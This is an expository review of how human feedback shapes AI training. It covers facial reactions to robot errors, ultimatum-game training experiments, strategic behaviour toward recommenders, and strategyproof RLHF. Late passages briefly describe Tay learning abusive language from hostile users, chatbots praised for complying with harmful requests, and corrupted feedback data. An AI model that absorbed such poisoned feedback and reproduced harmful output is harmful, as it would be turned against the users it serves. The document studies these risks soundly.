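A robot that could detect its own mistakes from people's faces would be useful, but recent attempts show how hard this is with spontaneous reactions. Janssens, De Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes*, used recordings of 40 people who each had six conversations with Furhat, a talking robot head. Furhat explained recipes, but sometimes it interrupted, made an irrelevant comment, or gave too much or too little information. After each reply to the robot, participants pressed a button to indicate whether they had perceived a mistake. They reported one in 27% of about 2,600 exchanges.

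Janssens and colleagues trained programs to predict the button from the person's face. They measured success by the probability that a program gives a higher score to a random exchange with a mistake than to a random exchange without one. Guessing would achieve 0.5, and their best program achieved 0.48. To check that the method worked, they trained and tested it on short clips from an online GIF library, in which people looked either neutral or obviously confused. It achieved 0.78 on these clips, although the test included only about 28 of them.

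Human judges did no better with the real conversations. Seventeen people watched 20 silent clips and were right about whether a clip contained a mistake 56% of the time. They agreed with each other no more often than chance. Calling every clip free of mistakes would have scored 70%. The people in the clips had pressed the button, so they had noticed the mistakes, but their faces didn't show it clearly enough for either a program or a person to see.

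The button may be part of the reason, since someone who can report a mistake by pressing it has less need to frown. Janssens and colleagues raise this possibility, and also note that the robot never responded to people's expressions and that its mistakes had no consequences for them. The museum visitors had keys to press too, but their faces were somewhat readable, perhaps because they cared more about Mario than the participants in the cooking experiment cared about a recipe. Janssens and colleagues also ask whether people would have shown more confusion to a human teacher, but they couldn't test this because their experiment had no human partner.

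A person's face can reveal a mistake only if that person considers it a mistake. *ERR@HRI 2.0 Challenge* (2025), which describes a public competition to detect robot errors, lists 414 errors from the system's perspective in 101 conversations but only 224 from the user's.

The next competition in the series, described in *ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge* (Parreira, Spitale and colleagues, 2026), used webcam videos of 45 people watching 46 short films of robots and humans, 40 of which showed something going wrong. The organisers built a program to tell from a viewer's face whether the film showed a failure. Averaged over failures and non-failures, its accuracy was 50.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. The program had few examples of reactions to uneventful films, and its output was mostly "failure". Three teams submitted working programs, and each beat the organisers' program in at least one part of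 the competition, but the paper doesn't give their scores.

Other results are more encouraging. For *Why the face?* (2025), Parreira, Bremers and colleagues filmed people from below with two infrared cameras on a neckband while they watched similar films alone. A program using these recordings detected reactions to failure better than programs using an ordinary camera, and it worked especially well when it had already trained on the same person. That suggests spontaneous reactions are more consistent within one person than between people. *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions* (2025) describes a robot arm that detects both facial movements and spoken reactions, and users can also tell it directly that something has gone wrong.

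### Why clearer expressions can make worse training data

A program's accuracy on posed faces doesn't measure how well it will do with spontaneous ones, and it can even lead a developer to choose the wrong program. Developers may still be tempted to ask people for big, obvious expressions, because the resulting data give high accuracy.

Suppose a company wants its kitchen robot to tell from a person's face whether a task went well. The table gives invented figures for how often people make each expression when they pose for the robot and when they just react.

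| Expression | Posed, task went well | Posed, task went badly | Spontaneous, task went well | Spontaneous, task went badly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile | 85% | 5% | 30% | 50% |
| No expression | 10% | 10% | 60% | 20% |
| Frown | 5% | 85% | 10% | 30% |

If half of all tasks go well, a program trained on the posed faces will learn that a smile means success and a frown means failure, and will have to guess when it sees no expression. It will be right 90% of the time on posed faces. A program trained on the spontaneous faces will learn that no expression means success and that both smiles and frowns mean failure, and will be right 70% of the time on spontaneous faces. The first program looks better in testing, but in a home where people react spontaneously, it will be right 50% of the time, no better than chance, while the second will still be right 70%.

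These figures assume that people who pose make a different expression from their spontaneous one, as the frustrated students and employees seem to have done. If posing only exaggerates the same expression, the damage is smaller, because developers can correct for that by rescaling. The livelier mouths in the Mario study fit either possibility.

Li and colleagues trained a network on people who were posing, but they do not report testing it on people who used only the keys. That test would have shown whether posed faces were an acceptable substitute for spontaneous ones in that game. They would have been if accuracy had stayed near 66%, the figure for the network trained on the keys-only group. If it had fallen towards 50%, the extra clarity of posed faces would have been useless outside the posed condition.

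Posed expressions are still useful for some purposes. In the neckband study, participants first spent about five minutes copying facial movements from a video. The researchers used these movements to train their software on how an image of a person's chin corresponds to the rest of the face. They then used the spontaneous reactions to train another program on which movements follow a failure. Posed movements are suitable for the first task because it depends only on how the face moves, while the second also depends on why the person made the movement.

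### Users who find out about the camera

EMPATHIC could have the opposite mismatch. Its network learned from people who had not heard that their faces would train anything. The owner of a robot that used it would probably find out that her face was training the robot, from the manual or from seeing it change course whenever she frowned. She might then frown harder to make sure the robot detected it, as the woman in the kitchen may have done.

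Neither study shows how large this change would be, because neither included people who knew that their faces trained the agent but had no instructions about what expressions to make. The museum visitors knew but were told to pose, and the people watching the bus knew only that someone was recording them. Comparing the two studies doesn't help either, since they differ in task, payment and measure of success.

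Cui and colleagues were more worried about manipulation than about exaggeration. They warn that people who know a system adapts to their reactions may change those reactions to control what it does. Their example is a hospital robot learning to move through busy corridors without getting in the way. One person who deliberately scowled at it could change how it behaved around everyone else.

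## Feedback chosen to steer what the system learns

A scowl at a hospital robot is weak evidence of how much someone wants to change what the robot does, because scowling requires no sacrifice. Giving up money to influence a machine is stronger evidence. In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) tested whether people would do that.

### Paying to teach a machine fairness

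Their experiments use the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a responder a share of $10, and both get nothing if the responder rejects the offer. A responder who cared only about money would accept even $1, but people often reject offers below about 30% of the total.

In the first experiment, 213 people recruited online played 24 rounds as the responder. Half the offers came from "AI" and half from another participant, and a plain icon showed which. Offers ranged from $1 to $6, and the researchers counted anything under $4 as unfair. They told 110 participants that their responses would train an AI they would face in a later session. In every round, these participants also saw a picture of a webcam and the words "Offer used to train AI". The other 103 heard nothing about training.

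This comes close to isolating how people's behavior changes when they know their responses train a machine, because both groups received the same range of offers and nothing participants did changed later offers.

People who thought they were training an AI rejected more unfair offers than the other group, but accepted fair ones about as often. Participants received only 5% of what they had earned in one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a $3 offer could cost at most 15 cents. Someone who rejected every unfair offer gave up about 5 cents on average. The later session would pay 15%, so an AI that had learned to offer $5 instead of $2 could be worth another 45 cents there. The rejections may therefore have been a sensible investment.

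The second experiment, with 335 people, added a group who were told that the AI would face only other participants. They rejected unfair offers about as often as people who were training an AI for themselves, and both groups did so more often than people who heard nothing about training. Treiman and colleagues chart the acceptance rates without giving percentages, so the table shows rough differences estimated from their test statistics. Each figure is the drop in acceptance compared with the group that heard nothing about training, divided by the typical spread between people.

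| Experiment | Who would face the AI | Drop for unfair offers | Drop for fair offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | The participant | 0.4 | none detected |
| Second | The participant | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Second | Other people | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The drop for fair offers in the second experiment came mostly from offers of $4, which people seem to have judged more strictly when training an AI. Treiman and colleagues conclude that people want to make AI fair even when they gain nothing from it. Another possibility they mention is that people trained an AI for others in the hope that others would do the same for them.

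Whether an offer came from a person or an AI made no statistically significant difference in either experiment, although most of the earlier studies that Treiman and colleagues review found that people accept more unfair offers from a machine. In the economic games with ChatGPT, people also treated the machine less generously than a person. A plain icon may not have been enough to make the human proposers seem real. But these participants were influenced more by what their answer would teach than by who had made the offer.

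### Instinct or plan?

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (2024), by the same three researchers, reports five experiments with human and AI proposers. Again, people who thought they were training an AI rejected more unfair offers, whether or not they could benefit. Each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, from Washington University in St. Louis. The first two experiments seem to use the two designs from 2023, so the papers may share some data.

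The picture of the webcam could have made people feel watched, and people who feel watched may want to look principled. GovTech's *As We Train AI, Researchers Find It May Be Training Us* describes a version without the picture, in which participants still gave up money. This makes the feeling of being watched a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out, because people who are told their choices will train an AI also know that somebody will use those choices.

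The researchers invited participants back two or three days later and told them that they were no longer training an AI. Those who had trained one before kept rejecting unfair offers as they had in the first session. Treiman and colleagues describe this as a habit, which would be surprising after a task that took about five minutes. Participants may also have remembered their earlier answers and wanted to be consistent, or the first session may have changed what they considered a fair offer.

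If participants believed what the researchers told them, they can't have been trying to teach the AI when they rejected offers in the second session. In Washington University's statement, Kool says they may not have been thinking about future consequences even in the first session. The researchers hadn't asked about their motives, and he suggests that the experiment may just have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers.

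*Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (2025) reports three experiments that tried to separate instinct from calculation. Participants again responded to offers, but this time some of them were training an AI that would take the responder's role in a follow-up session, with proposals coming from the person who trained it or from other participants.

The change gives a selfish person who will face the AI a reason to accept low offers. If she accepts $2, she gets that money now and teaches the AI to accept $2. She can then offer it $2 later and keep $8, for a total of $10. If she rejects the $2, she gets nothing now and teaches the AI to reject low offers. If it then accepts only an equal split, she ends up with $5.

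Participants rejected unfair offers even though they could have earned more in both sessions by accepting them. Treiman and colleagues take this as a sign that people rely on intuition when they train an AI. But this interpretation equates deliberation with trying to earn more money. A participant could also think carefully, decide that she wants AI systems to insist on fair treatment, and knowingly give up money for it. The rejections are therefore better evidence that participants weren't just trying to maximize their earnings than that they didn't plan ahead.

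Intuition alone also can't explain why hearing about training makes a difference, since people in the other group have the same intuitions. One possible explanation is that hearing about it changes what people ask themselves. Someone who sees an offer of $2 as a payment may only wonder whether she wants $2. If she sees it as a lesson, she may wonder whether $2 is right, and her intuitive answer to that question may be different.

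Telling people that they are training an AI affects their behavior only if they take in the information. *Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026) describes two more experiments, which imitated the consent notices that privacy laws increasingly require. Most participants agreed to train an AI, but most chose not to read how it would use their data. Those who agreed without reading behaved much like people who knew nothing about the training. Those who read the information rejected more unfair offers, and a detailed notice had about the same effect as a brief one.

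People who choose to read such a notice may have cared more about fairness to begin with, so reading it may not have caused the whole difference. Either way, a developer's data would mix choices people made to teach the system with choices they made as ordinary players, and a record of who had consented wouldn't show which were which.

### Distorted data or better instructions?

If someone would normally accept an offer of $3 but rejects it to train an AI, her rejection is misleading evidence of which offers she accepts in everyday life. It may still accurately reflect what she thinks an AI should offer.

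The difference can determine what the AI learns. Suppose an AI proposer tries to keep as much of the $10 as it can. It has to estimate how often people will accept each offer. The table gives invented acceptance rates for people who are just playing and for people who know they are training the AI.

| Offer | AI keeps if accepted | Accepted in ordinary play | AI's average take | Accepted during training | AI's average take |
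|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | $7 | 85% | $5.95 | 60% | $4.20 |
| $5 | $5 | 100% | $5.00 | 100% | $5.00 |

An AI that learned from ordinary play would offer $3, while one that learned from the training choices would offer $5. If people go back to ordinary play after training, the second AI will misjudge them and earn about a dollar less per game than it could have, but it will also treat them the way its trainers wanted.

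The argument that such data is distorted is strongest when a machine has to predict people or fit in with them. In GovTech's article, Treiman gives the example of self-driving cars. People who know they are training a car may drive especially carefully, and the car will learn to drive perfectly. But she thinks perfect driving might be more dangerous in a city like St. Louis, where drivers often run short yellow lights. The driver behind may expect the car to go through, and a car trained on unusually careful people wouldn't have learned to account for that.

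The data may be better evidence than ordinary choices, which don't always show what people approve of. Someone who accepts $2 may find the offer insulting but still want the money. A system that treated her acceptance as approval would learn that insulting offers are fine. Telling her that she is training an AI gives her a reason to consider her opinion of the offer as well as the money. The group that trained an AI for other people is especially informative because its members weren't preparing to bargain with the AI themselves.

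That argument holds only if people understand what their choices will teach the AI. Treiman and colleagues never told participants how the AI would learn. It could have learned to make fair offers, to earn as much as possible or even to leave participants with as little as possible, and a rejection would have had different consequences in each case. The researchers expect that people would adapt if they knew. For example, they might punish low offers more harshly if told that the AI was trained only to maximise its own earnings.

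People also disagree about what is fair outside games with an obvious equal split. Treiman and colleagues mention the debate over who should receive a donated kidney, which involves waiting time, age and urgency. They warn that doctors might train a system to confirm their own diagnoses. A doctor who did that would be sincerely telling the system what she wanted, but she might still make the system worse for patients.

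So when people know what they are teaching a system and have no private stake in it, their training choices are the better guide to how the system should behave. Those choices are less useful for predicting how people will behave, so a developer who needs both kinds of information can't get them from one set of choices.

### Managing a recommender

Treiman told a newspaper, in an article that GovTech republished, that the idea for this research came from her social media feed. If she paused on a video for a few seconds, she would see more like it, so she started swiping quickly past some videos to avoid getting similar ones. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested how common this sort of behaviour is.

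They compare two kinds of user. A naive user reacts to each item in whatever way gives her the most enjoyment now. If *z* is the item and *b* is her behaviour, she picks the *b* that maximises

U(*z*, *b*),

where U is her enjoyment. A strategic user also considers what the algorithm will show her next. She maximises her expected total over all T items,

U(*z*₁, *b*₁) + U(*z*₂, *b*₂) + … + U(*z*_T, *b*_T),

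where each later item depends on what she did earlier and on how she thinks the algorithm works.

For example, suppose a woman would get 3 points of enjoyment from a cat video. She thinks that if she watches it, her next ten videos will all be about cats and worth 1 point each. If she skips it, she expects ten varied videos worth 2 points each. She therefore expects 3 + 10 = 13 points from watching and 20 from skipping. She skips a video she would have enjoyed, and the algorithm records that she isn't interested in cats.

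A naive user's behaviour doesn't depend on her beliefs about the algorithm or on whether she will receive more recommendations. Cen and colleagues therefore varied both. They built a music player, recruited 750 people and analysed data from 657 of them. Each person listened to two five-minute sessions of songs and could like, dislike, skip or restart them. The player picked songs at random, so the participants' behaviour never affected which songs it picked.

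The researchers told half the participants that the player would learn their tastes and recommend music to them at the end. They told the other half that the study was about what the general population likes. Before the second session, they also told a third of the participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes. Another third heard that it would give more weight to how long they listened to each song, and the rest got no new information.

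People who heard that likes and dislikes mattered rated an average of 11.7 songs in the second session, compared with 6.4 for people who heard that listening time mattered. The group with no new information fell in between, which suggests that people already assume music services learn from likes. Cen and colleagues also expected the listening-time group to spend longer on songs they wanted more of and less time on the others. That group's listening times did vary more, but the difference was not statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests.

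The promise of recommendations also led participants to give 3.6 more likes and dislikes, skip 3 more songs within the first five seconds and click the player's other controls about 7 more times. They spent nearly a fifth less time on each song. They seem to have hurried through the music to give the algorithm more information, even though this meant hearing less of what they enjoyed.

People in experiments sometimes do what they think the researchers want, which psychologists call a demand effect. Someone who hears that an algorithm pays attention to likes may press the button more often to be cooperative. Cen and colleagues argue that demand effects can't be the main explanation. Participants clicked the player's other controls more when they expected recommendations, even though nobody had told them those clicks were recorded. Likes and dislikes also fell when people were told only about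 listening time, although that message didn't mention them. The promise of recommendations changed people's behavior even when they were told nothing about what the algorithm tracked.

These checks make simple obedience unlikely, but they don't rule out every alternative. People who hear that an algorithm mainly considers listening time may infer that likes matter less, so a participant who was just trying to cooperate might also stop using them. The promise of personal recommendations may also have made the session more interesting, and interested people click more. The people with the most to gain responded most, which is some evidence that participants were trying to steer the system. Among those who used music recommendation services more than once a week, the promise added about 4.7 likes and dislikes, compared with 1.5 among the rest. Both older and younger participants changed their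 behaviour.

The experiment also can't show how many of the extra signals were false. A person who presses "like" on six songs instead of three may like all six and have decided that it is now worth saying so. Cen and colleagues count this as strategic because it depends on her beliefs about the algorithm, but it is gaming only if she presses "like" on a song she didn't like. An honest increase in likes would still mislead a system that assumed every song without a like had disappointed her.

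The survey after the experiment gives better evidence of false signals. Cen and colleagues asked whether people ever tried to "talk" to their algorithms or hide things from them, and nearly half clearly said they did. Some ignored things they liked to avoid getting too many similar recommendations. Others used a private browsing mode or kept separate accounts for different moods. Some said they did not want to manipulate their algorithm.

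The number may be inflated, because the question gave examples, such as giving a song a thumbs-up just to get similar songs, and participants had just spent ten minutes with a player that described its own algorithm. The question also didn't measure how often anyone did these things, so someone who once avoided an advert for shoes would count the same as someone who chose every click with the algorithm in mind. Still, the result suggests that hidden preferences are a normal part of recommendation data.

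Cen and colleagues point out that users' behaviour under one algorithm may not predict their behaviour under another. If a service that had always relied on likes switched to listening time, its users might start spending less time on songs they enjoy. Models trained on their old listening times would then underestimate how much they liked those songs. Cen and colleagues also describe theoretical work by Haupt and others in which users exaggerate how much they differ from other groups in order to get suitable recommendations, which particularly affects people with minority tastes.

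### When exaggeration pays

People who share a system have another reason to misreport what they want, because the system also learns from people who want something different. Suppose five people rate how detailed a shared assistant's answers should be, on a scale from 0 to 10, and the developer uses the average. Four of them report 2, 3, 5 and 6, and the fifth wants 6. If she reports 6, the average is 4.4, but if she reports 10, it is 5.2, which is closer to what she wants.

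This rater wants the developer to believe something false about her, unlike a listener who smiles broadly to show that she likes a song. How much she should exaggerate depends on the other raters' reports. To make the average of the five reports equal her favourite value, she would have to report five times that value minus the sum of the other four. Her favourite value is 6 and the other reports sum to 16, so she would need to report 30 − 16 = 14. That is off the scale, so she reports 10. Someone who wanted 5 would report 25 − 16 = 9.

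The others can do the same. If all five know one another's preferences and exaggerate as much as it helps them, the people who want 2 and 3 will both report 0, the one who wants 5 will report 5, and the two who want 6 will report 10. Nobody can then improve her result by changing her report. The average is 5, which is a reasonable compromise, but the individual reports are nearly useless because they make people with moderate differences look like two opposed groups. If only some people exaggerate, they gain influence at the expense of those who don't.

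Using the median, or middle report, removes the incentive to exaggerate. If the honest reports are 2, 3, 5, 6 and 6, the median is 5, and it stays 5 if the last rater reports 10 instead. A rater who wants a result above 5 can change the median only by reporting a number below 5, which would lower it. The same reasoning applies in reverse to raters who want a result below 5, and the rater in the middle already has what she wants.

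| Fifth rater's report | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 6 (honest) | 4.4 | 5 |
| 10 (exaggerated) | 5.2 | 5 |

This protection holds only if the choice lies on a single scale and each person has one favourite point and likes results less the further they are from it in either direction. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. Suppose the fifth rater likes long explanations best, but would rather have a short summary than something in between. If she honestly reports 10, the median is 5, but if she reports 1, the median is 3, which she prefers, so she has a reason to lie.

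People must also care only about the result. Someone who wants to be on record as demanding more detail may report 10 whatever the rule. Each person must have just one report, since a rater with several accounts can shift the middle. When the number of reports is even, averaging the two middle ones can reward exaggeration. With honest reports of 2, 3, 5 and 6, averaging the middle two gives 4, but the person who wants 5 could report 6 and raise the result to 4.5. Always taking the lower of the two middle reports, or always the higher, avoids this.

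The median also ignores how strongly people feel. If three people slightly prefer more detail and two find long answers unusable, the median reflects the three's preference. An average lets the two pull the result towards them, but it also rewards exaggeration for the same reason.

### A method that rewards honesty, and its price

People who train chatbots usually choose between two answers instead of scoring them, but they can still exaggerate. In the standard model of such choices, someone who values one answer a point more than the other picks it about 73% of the time. If she picks it 95% of the time, she appears to value it three points more. An annotator who wants shorter answers can therefore increase her influence by always choosing the shorter one.

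Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) studied this problem mathematically in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They call a training method strategyproof if no annotator can expect a better result by misrepresenting her preferences, whatever the other annotators do. They show that two recent methods for learning from people with different preferences are not strategyproof.

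One of their examples has two annotators and two possible behaviours, which can be thought of as chatbot answers. The first annotator cares only about brevity and the second only about warmth. Answer A scores 0.5 on both, and answer B scores 0.75 on brevity and 0 on warmth. The method picks the answer with the higher total value to the two annotators.

| What the first annotator reports | Total for A | Total for B | Chosen answer | Her real benefit |
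|---|---|---|---|---|
| She likes brevity and doesn't care about warmth | 1 | 0.75 | A | 0.5 |
| She likes brevity and dislikes warmth equally | 0.5 | 0.75 | B | 0.75 |

By pretending to dislike warmth, she gets the answer she prefers, but the second annotator gets nothing and the real total benefit falls from 1 to 0.75. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, one strategic annotator among many can make the trained system almost useless to the group by overstating her preference about a quality nobody actually cares about.

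The paper's main negative result is that preventing strategic feedback can be just as harmful. Without further assumptions, any strategyproof method (one that gives annotators no incentive to misreport their preferences) will in some cases achieve at most 1/*k* of the best possible total benefit with *k* annotators, or a tenth with ten annotators.

The proof treats each training problem as an election in which the candidates are the system's possible behaviours. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory allows only two kinds of strategyproof rule. The rule can always follow the same voter, which is terrible if everyone else wants the opposite, or always choose between the same two options, which is terrible if both are bad. The median is an exception only because single-peaked preferences exclude the cases that cause the problem. Kleine Buening and colleagues credit Hervé Moulin's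 1980 work for the insight that a median can be strategyproof under the right conditions.

They then look for similar conditions in RLHF. They assume that each annotator's preferences are a weighted sum of known qualities, such as brevity and warmth, and that the system can adjust each quality without affecting the others. This turns one complicated election into a separate question about each quality. Their method works in four steps:

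1. Estimate each annotator's weights from her own choices.
2. Calculate a range of plausible weights around each estimate.
3. Take the median weight for each quality across annotators, for every combination of plausible values.
4. Choose the behaviour that does best if the least favourable of these medians is correct.

In the simplest case, with exact estimates, taking the median weight amounts to a majority vote on each quality. If most annotators want more warmth, the median weight for warmth is positive and the system becomes as warm as it can. An annotator who exaggerates her preference for warmth tenfold still has only one vote.

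With real data, the estimates contain errors, and an annotator might gain a little by exploiting them. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that the most she can gain shrinks in proportion to

κ · √(*d*/*n*),

where *d* is the number of qualities, *n* is the number of comparisons she makes, and κ is larger when her comparisons reveal less about some of the ways the system could behave. Four times as many comparisons cut the possible gain in half. κ matters because a false report could push the system towards any behaviour, including ones that her comparisons barely cover.

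The price appears in the guarantee about how good the trained system will be. Leaving out constants, logarithms and coverage, the loss compared with the best system is at most

√(*d*/*k*) + *k* · √(*d*/*n*).

The first part falls as the number of annotators grows, because the median weight gets closer to the average. This may not happen if a small group feels much more strongly than everyone else. The second part rises with the number of annotators. If a company doubles that number, each annotator must make four times as many comparisons to keep the second part the same, so the company needs eight times as many in total. The two parts together give an upper limit on the loss, and the real loss may be smaller, but the limit includes the extra factor of *k* even when all the annotators agree.

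The assumption that a system can adjust each quality separately is also hard to meet, because a warmer answer is often longer and a more cautious one is often less useful. The guarantee doesn't apply when qualities are linked in this way. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove their results but don't test the method on people, and they leave more complex preferences to future work.

Other researchers have proposed paying annotators in ways that make honesty profitable. Kleine Buening and colleagues think this is often impractical. It would be especially hard to do with ordinary users, who give feedback without a contract. People may also be less honest with machines. Treiman and colleagues cite a coin-toss experiment in which people were more likely to cheat when they reported their results to a machine than to a person.

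### Users who want the system to fail

Some users would be happy to see a system behave badly, unlike strategic annotators, who want one that suits them. The best-known case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft launched on Twitter in 2016 to learn from its conversations. Treiman and colleagues recount that users deliberately taught it racist, sexist and antisemitic language, and Microsoft had to shut it down within 16 hours.

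Treiman and colleagues take Tay as a sign that people change their behaviour when they can train an AI. It is weak evidence on its own, since some people are abusive to chatbots anyway and there was no similar chatbot that people knew couldn't learn. But abuse usually ends with the conversation, whereas Tay could repeat what it had learned to other users. This gave hostile users an audience, which may have attracted more of them.

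A milder version of the problem appears in the chat logs in which some users praised a chatbot for going along with harmful requests. Their praise may have been sincere, but training a model on it would still produce a more harmful chatbot, so even honest feedback can be unsafe to learn from.

Methods that remove the reward for exaggeration give only partial protection against hostile users. Suppose two hostile users join the five raters and both report 0. The average falls from 4.4 to 3.1, and the median falls from 5 to 3. The median limits what one person can achieve with an extreme report, but it doesn't stop that person from recruiting others to do the same. It works much better in a large group that mostly agrees. Suppose 100 people report their preferences, with 60 choosing 5 and the rest divided equally above and below. Adding ten hostile reports of 0 leaves the median at 5.

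Later research on RLHF has treated hostile feedback as a separate problem. Kleine Buening and colleagues describe several projects from 2024 on how to learn well when someone has corrupted a certain share of the training data. Some cover only reversed preferences, while one also covers tampering with the examples that people compare. These methods don't require knowing what the hostile users want, but they require most of the data to be sound. That isn't guaranteed for a public chatbot that learns from anyone who writes to it, because a small group with plenty of time can supply most of the messages on a subject.

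## Collecting feedback data that matches conditions of use

Most users don't want to corrupt a system, but it can still misinterpret their feedback if its training data came from people in a different situation. Collection conditions are what a developer told, paid and showed people while recording that data. Deployment conditions are the circumstances in which people ordinarily use the finished system.

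Suppose a company films people with a kitchen robot, and software scores how pleased they look. In the company's test kitchen, satisfied people average +2 and dissatisfied people average −2. Scores within each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The robot treats any score above 0 as satisfaction and is right 97.7% of the time.

People at home might react half as strongly, perhaps because they are busy with something else. The averages would then be +1 and −1, and if scores still varied as much within each group, the robot would be right only 84.1% of the time. Or people might react as strongly as before, but their scores might all be one point lower because they are less polite when no researcher is watching. The averages would then be +1 and −3, and the robot would make nearly all its errors with satisfied users.

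| Situation | Average scores | Right about satisfied users | Right about dissatisfied users | Share it counts as satisfied, if half are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test kitchen | +2 and −2 | 97.7% | 97.7% | 50% |
| Half-strength reactions | +1 and −1 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 50% |
| One point less courtesy | +1 and −3 | 84.1% | 99.9% | 42% |

When people react half as strongly, the robot judges each person less accurately, but its mistakes cancel out in the total. When people stop being courteous, overall accuracy falls less and is still 92%, but the robot looks less popular than it is. A manager who compared 42% with the test kitchen's 50% might conclude that the robot got worse after launch.

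### Correcting the scores with a small sample

The company can correct for some of this if it finds out what a small number of home users really thought. Let *m* be the midpoint between the average scores of satisfied and dissatisfied users at home, and *h* half the distance between those averages. Then

corrected score = 2 × (score − *m*) / *h*

moves the averages back to +2 and −2.

If people no longer add a point out of courtesy, *m* is −1 and *h* is 2, so the correction adds one point to every score. A user with a score of −0.5 now counts as satisfied, and accuracy returns to 97.7%. If reactions are half as strong, *m* is 0 and *h* is 1, so the correction doubles every score. This also doubles the variation within each group, so the groups overlap as much as before and accuracy stays at 84.1%.

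The sample is still useful in that case, because the robot can use it to work out how confident to be. If half of users are satisfied, a score of +1 means a 98% chance that the user is satisfied in the test kitchen but only an 88% chance at home. A robot that changes its habits only when it is 95% sure should wait for a score of about +1.5 at home.

The sample can be small. With 50 satisfied and 50 dissatisfied users, the estimate of *m* has a standard error of 0.1. If the estimate were off by two standard errors, the robot would still be right 97.5% of the time after the courtesy correction. With ten users in each group, an estimate off by two standard errors would leave accuracy at 96.6%.

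The company does need to know what these users thought, though. On its own, a fall in the average score from 0 to −1 could mean that everyone had dropped a point of courtesy, or that courtesy was unchanged and only a quarter of users were satisfied. Cui and colleagues corrected for an offset without labels of what people thought by subtracting a running average from each person's head position. That works because the camera's position is unrelated to anyone's opinion. Subtracting a running average from smile measurements would make a person who disliked everything the robot did look neutral.

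Getting good labels is the hard part. Politeness may also affect star ratings, and the few people who give them may not be typical. It's better to use a measure that doesn't depend on the audience, such as how much money the person won or lost, or whether they redid the robot's work. The correction also assumes that everyone's reactions shift in roughly the same way, so it can't fix scores from people who smile when they are frustrated or frown to get more of something they like.

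### What people believe when their reactions are recorded

Developers can avoid some of these corrections by choosing a collection method whose conditions resemble those of use. Every common method gets something wrong.

| Method | What people believe | What they get out of it | Likely mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records of conversations between people | A person will read this | Help with their own problem | More courtesy than a machine receives |
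| Hidden human playing the machine | A machine is responding | Usually a fee | The "machine" understands too much |
| Paid raters | Their judgments will train or test a system | A fee, whatever the system does | No personal need for the answer |
| Recordings with a withheld purpose | Researchers are recording them | A fee that may depend on the machine | Later users may know that their reactions train it |
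| Logs from deployed systems | They are using a machine, which may or may not learn | An answer to their own question | Nobody knows what they really thought |

Customer service records are cheap and plentiful, and they cover many problems that real customers had. Zhang and Yu removed greetings, pleasantries and empty messages from their records before training, which probably brought the data a little closer to what customers type to a chatbot. But such records contain no reactions to mistakes that only a chatbot would make, and rewriting the messages in several styles can't add them.

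In a Wizard of Oz study, a hidden person plays the part of the machine. Gratch and colleagues sometimes had a hidden operator control their animated interviewer, which was adequate for studying people's fear of being judged. The method would work poorly for studying how people speak to a device that often mishears them, because a human operator would rarely mishear them.

Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, used a version without a live operator. They drew boxes on photographs by hand and told participants that an AI had drawn them to mark human faces. They told some participants that the system was learning from their responses, then asked how much they agreed that it "correctly uses my feedback". The average answer was 4.71 on a 1-to-7 scale, which the researchers take as confirmation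 that participants believed what they were told.

That is weak confirmation, since 4 is neutral and the answers varied widely. The question also combines belief with approval. In an earlier experiment with the same photographs, *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020) found that people agreed more with a similar statement when the system's accuracy had risen than when it had stayed the same. Researchers who want to know whether participants believed a story should ask only about belief.

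In two nearly identical experiments in the 2026 paper, paid crowd workers took an average of 19 minutes to review a system's decisions, and students took 24. Honeycutt and colleagues point out that the workers earned a flat fee, so finishing early raised their hourly pay, while the students could earn only a fixed amount of course credit however fast they worked. Even so, about 3% of the workers failed the accuracy check, compared with about 10% of the students. The workers were experienced and had good records, so this is weak evidence about paid raters in general.

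A more basic problem is that paid raters judge answers to questions they didn't need to ask. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* that such ratings capture annotators' opinions in unnatural situations. They also compared the variety of requests in 500 examples from real chats and 500 from each of two annotated datasets. The average difference between two requests was 0.865 in the real chats, and 0.848 and 0.751 in the annotated datasets. So an annotated dataset can cover nearly as wide a range of subjects as real use, but this measure can't show whether the raters wanted the same things from an answer as the people who ask such questions.

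Cui and colleagues, who withheld their study's purpose from participants, probably drew stronger reactions to their simulated bus than ordinary use would. They let participants choose a vehicle, hoping this would make them care more about its success, although the choice changed only its appearance. They also made the bus change its plans at random now and then, partly to surprise participants. Participants had nothing to do but watch, whereas the researchers note that people in ordinary life are usually busy with their own tasks. If a program trained on these facial reactions were used in someone's home, the reactions there might well be half-strength, as in the kitchen example.

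### Learning from deployed use

Conversation logs avoid the artificial setting, and researchers have recently found ways to train models on them without asking anyone for ratings. Jin and colleagues used a language model to sort user messages from WildChat, a collection of shared ChatGPT conversations. About 27% of messages were opening requests and 40% were new requests. Another 27% gave feedback or clarification to improve an earlier answer, 5% repeated a request without adding anything, and just over 1% expressed praise or satisfaction.

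By these figures, about 38% of follow-up messages contain feedback. Liu and colleagues found a much higher share in their small sample, partly because they counted rephrased requests as negative feedback, while Jin and colleagues counted a substantial rewording as a new request. Both found that feedback dominates late in a conversation. Anyone who trains on this feedback will therefore be using data mostly from people who were dissatisfied enough to continue the conversation.

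Jin and colleagues had a model rewrite each unsatisfactory answer based on the user's complaint. They then trained the model to prefer the rewrite to the original, and showed it a summary of that user's past preferences. To test the result, they had another language model judge, from the user's point of view, whether the trained model's answers were better than ChatGPT's original ones.

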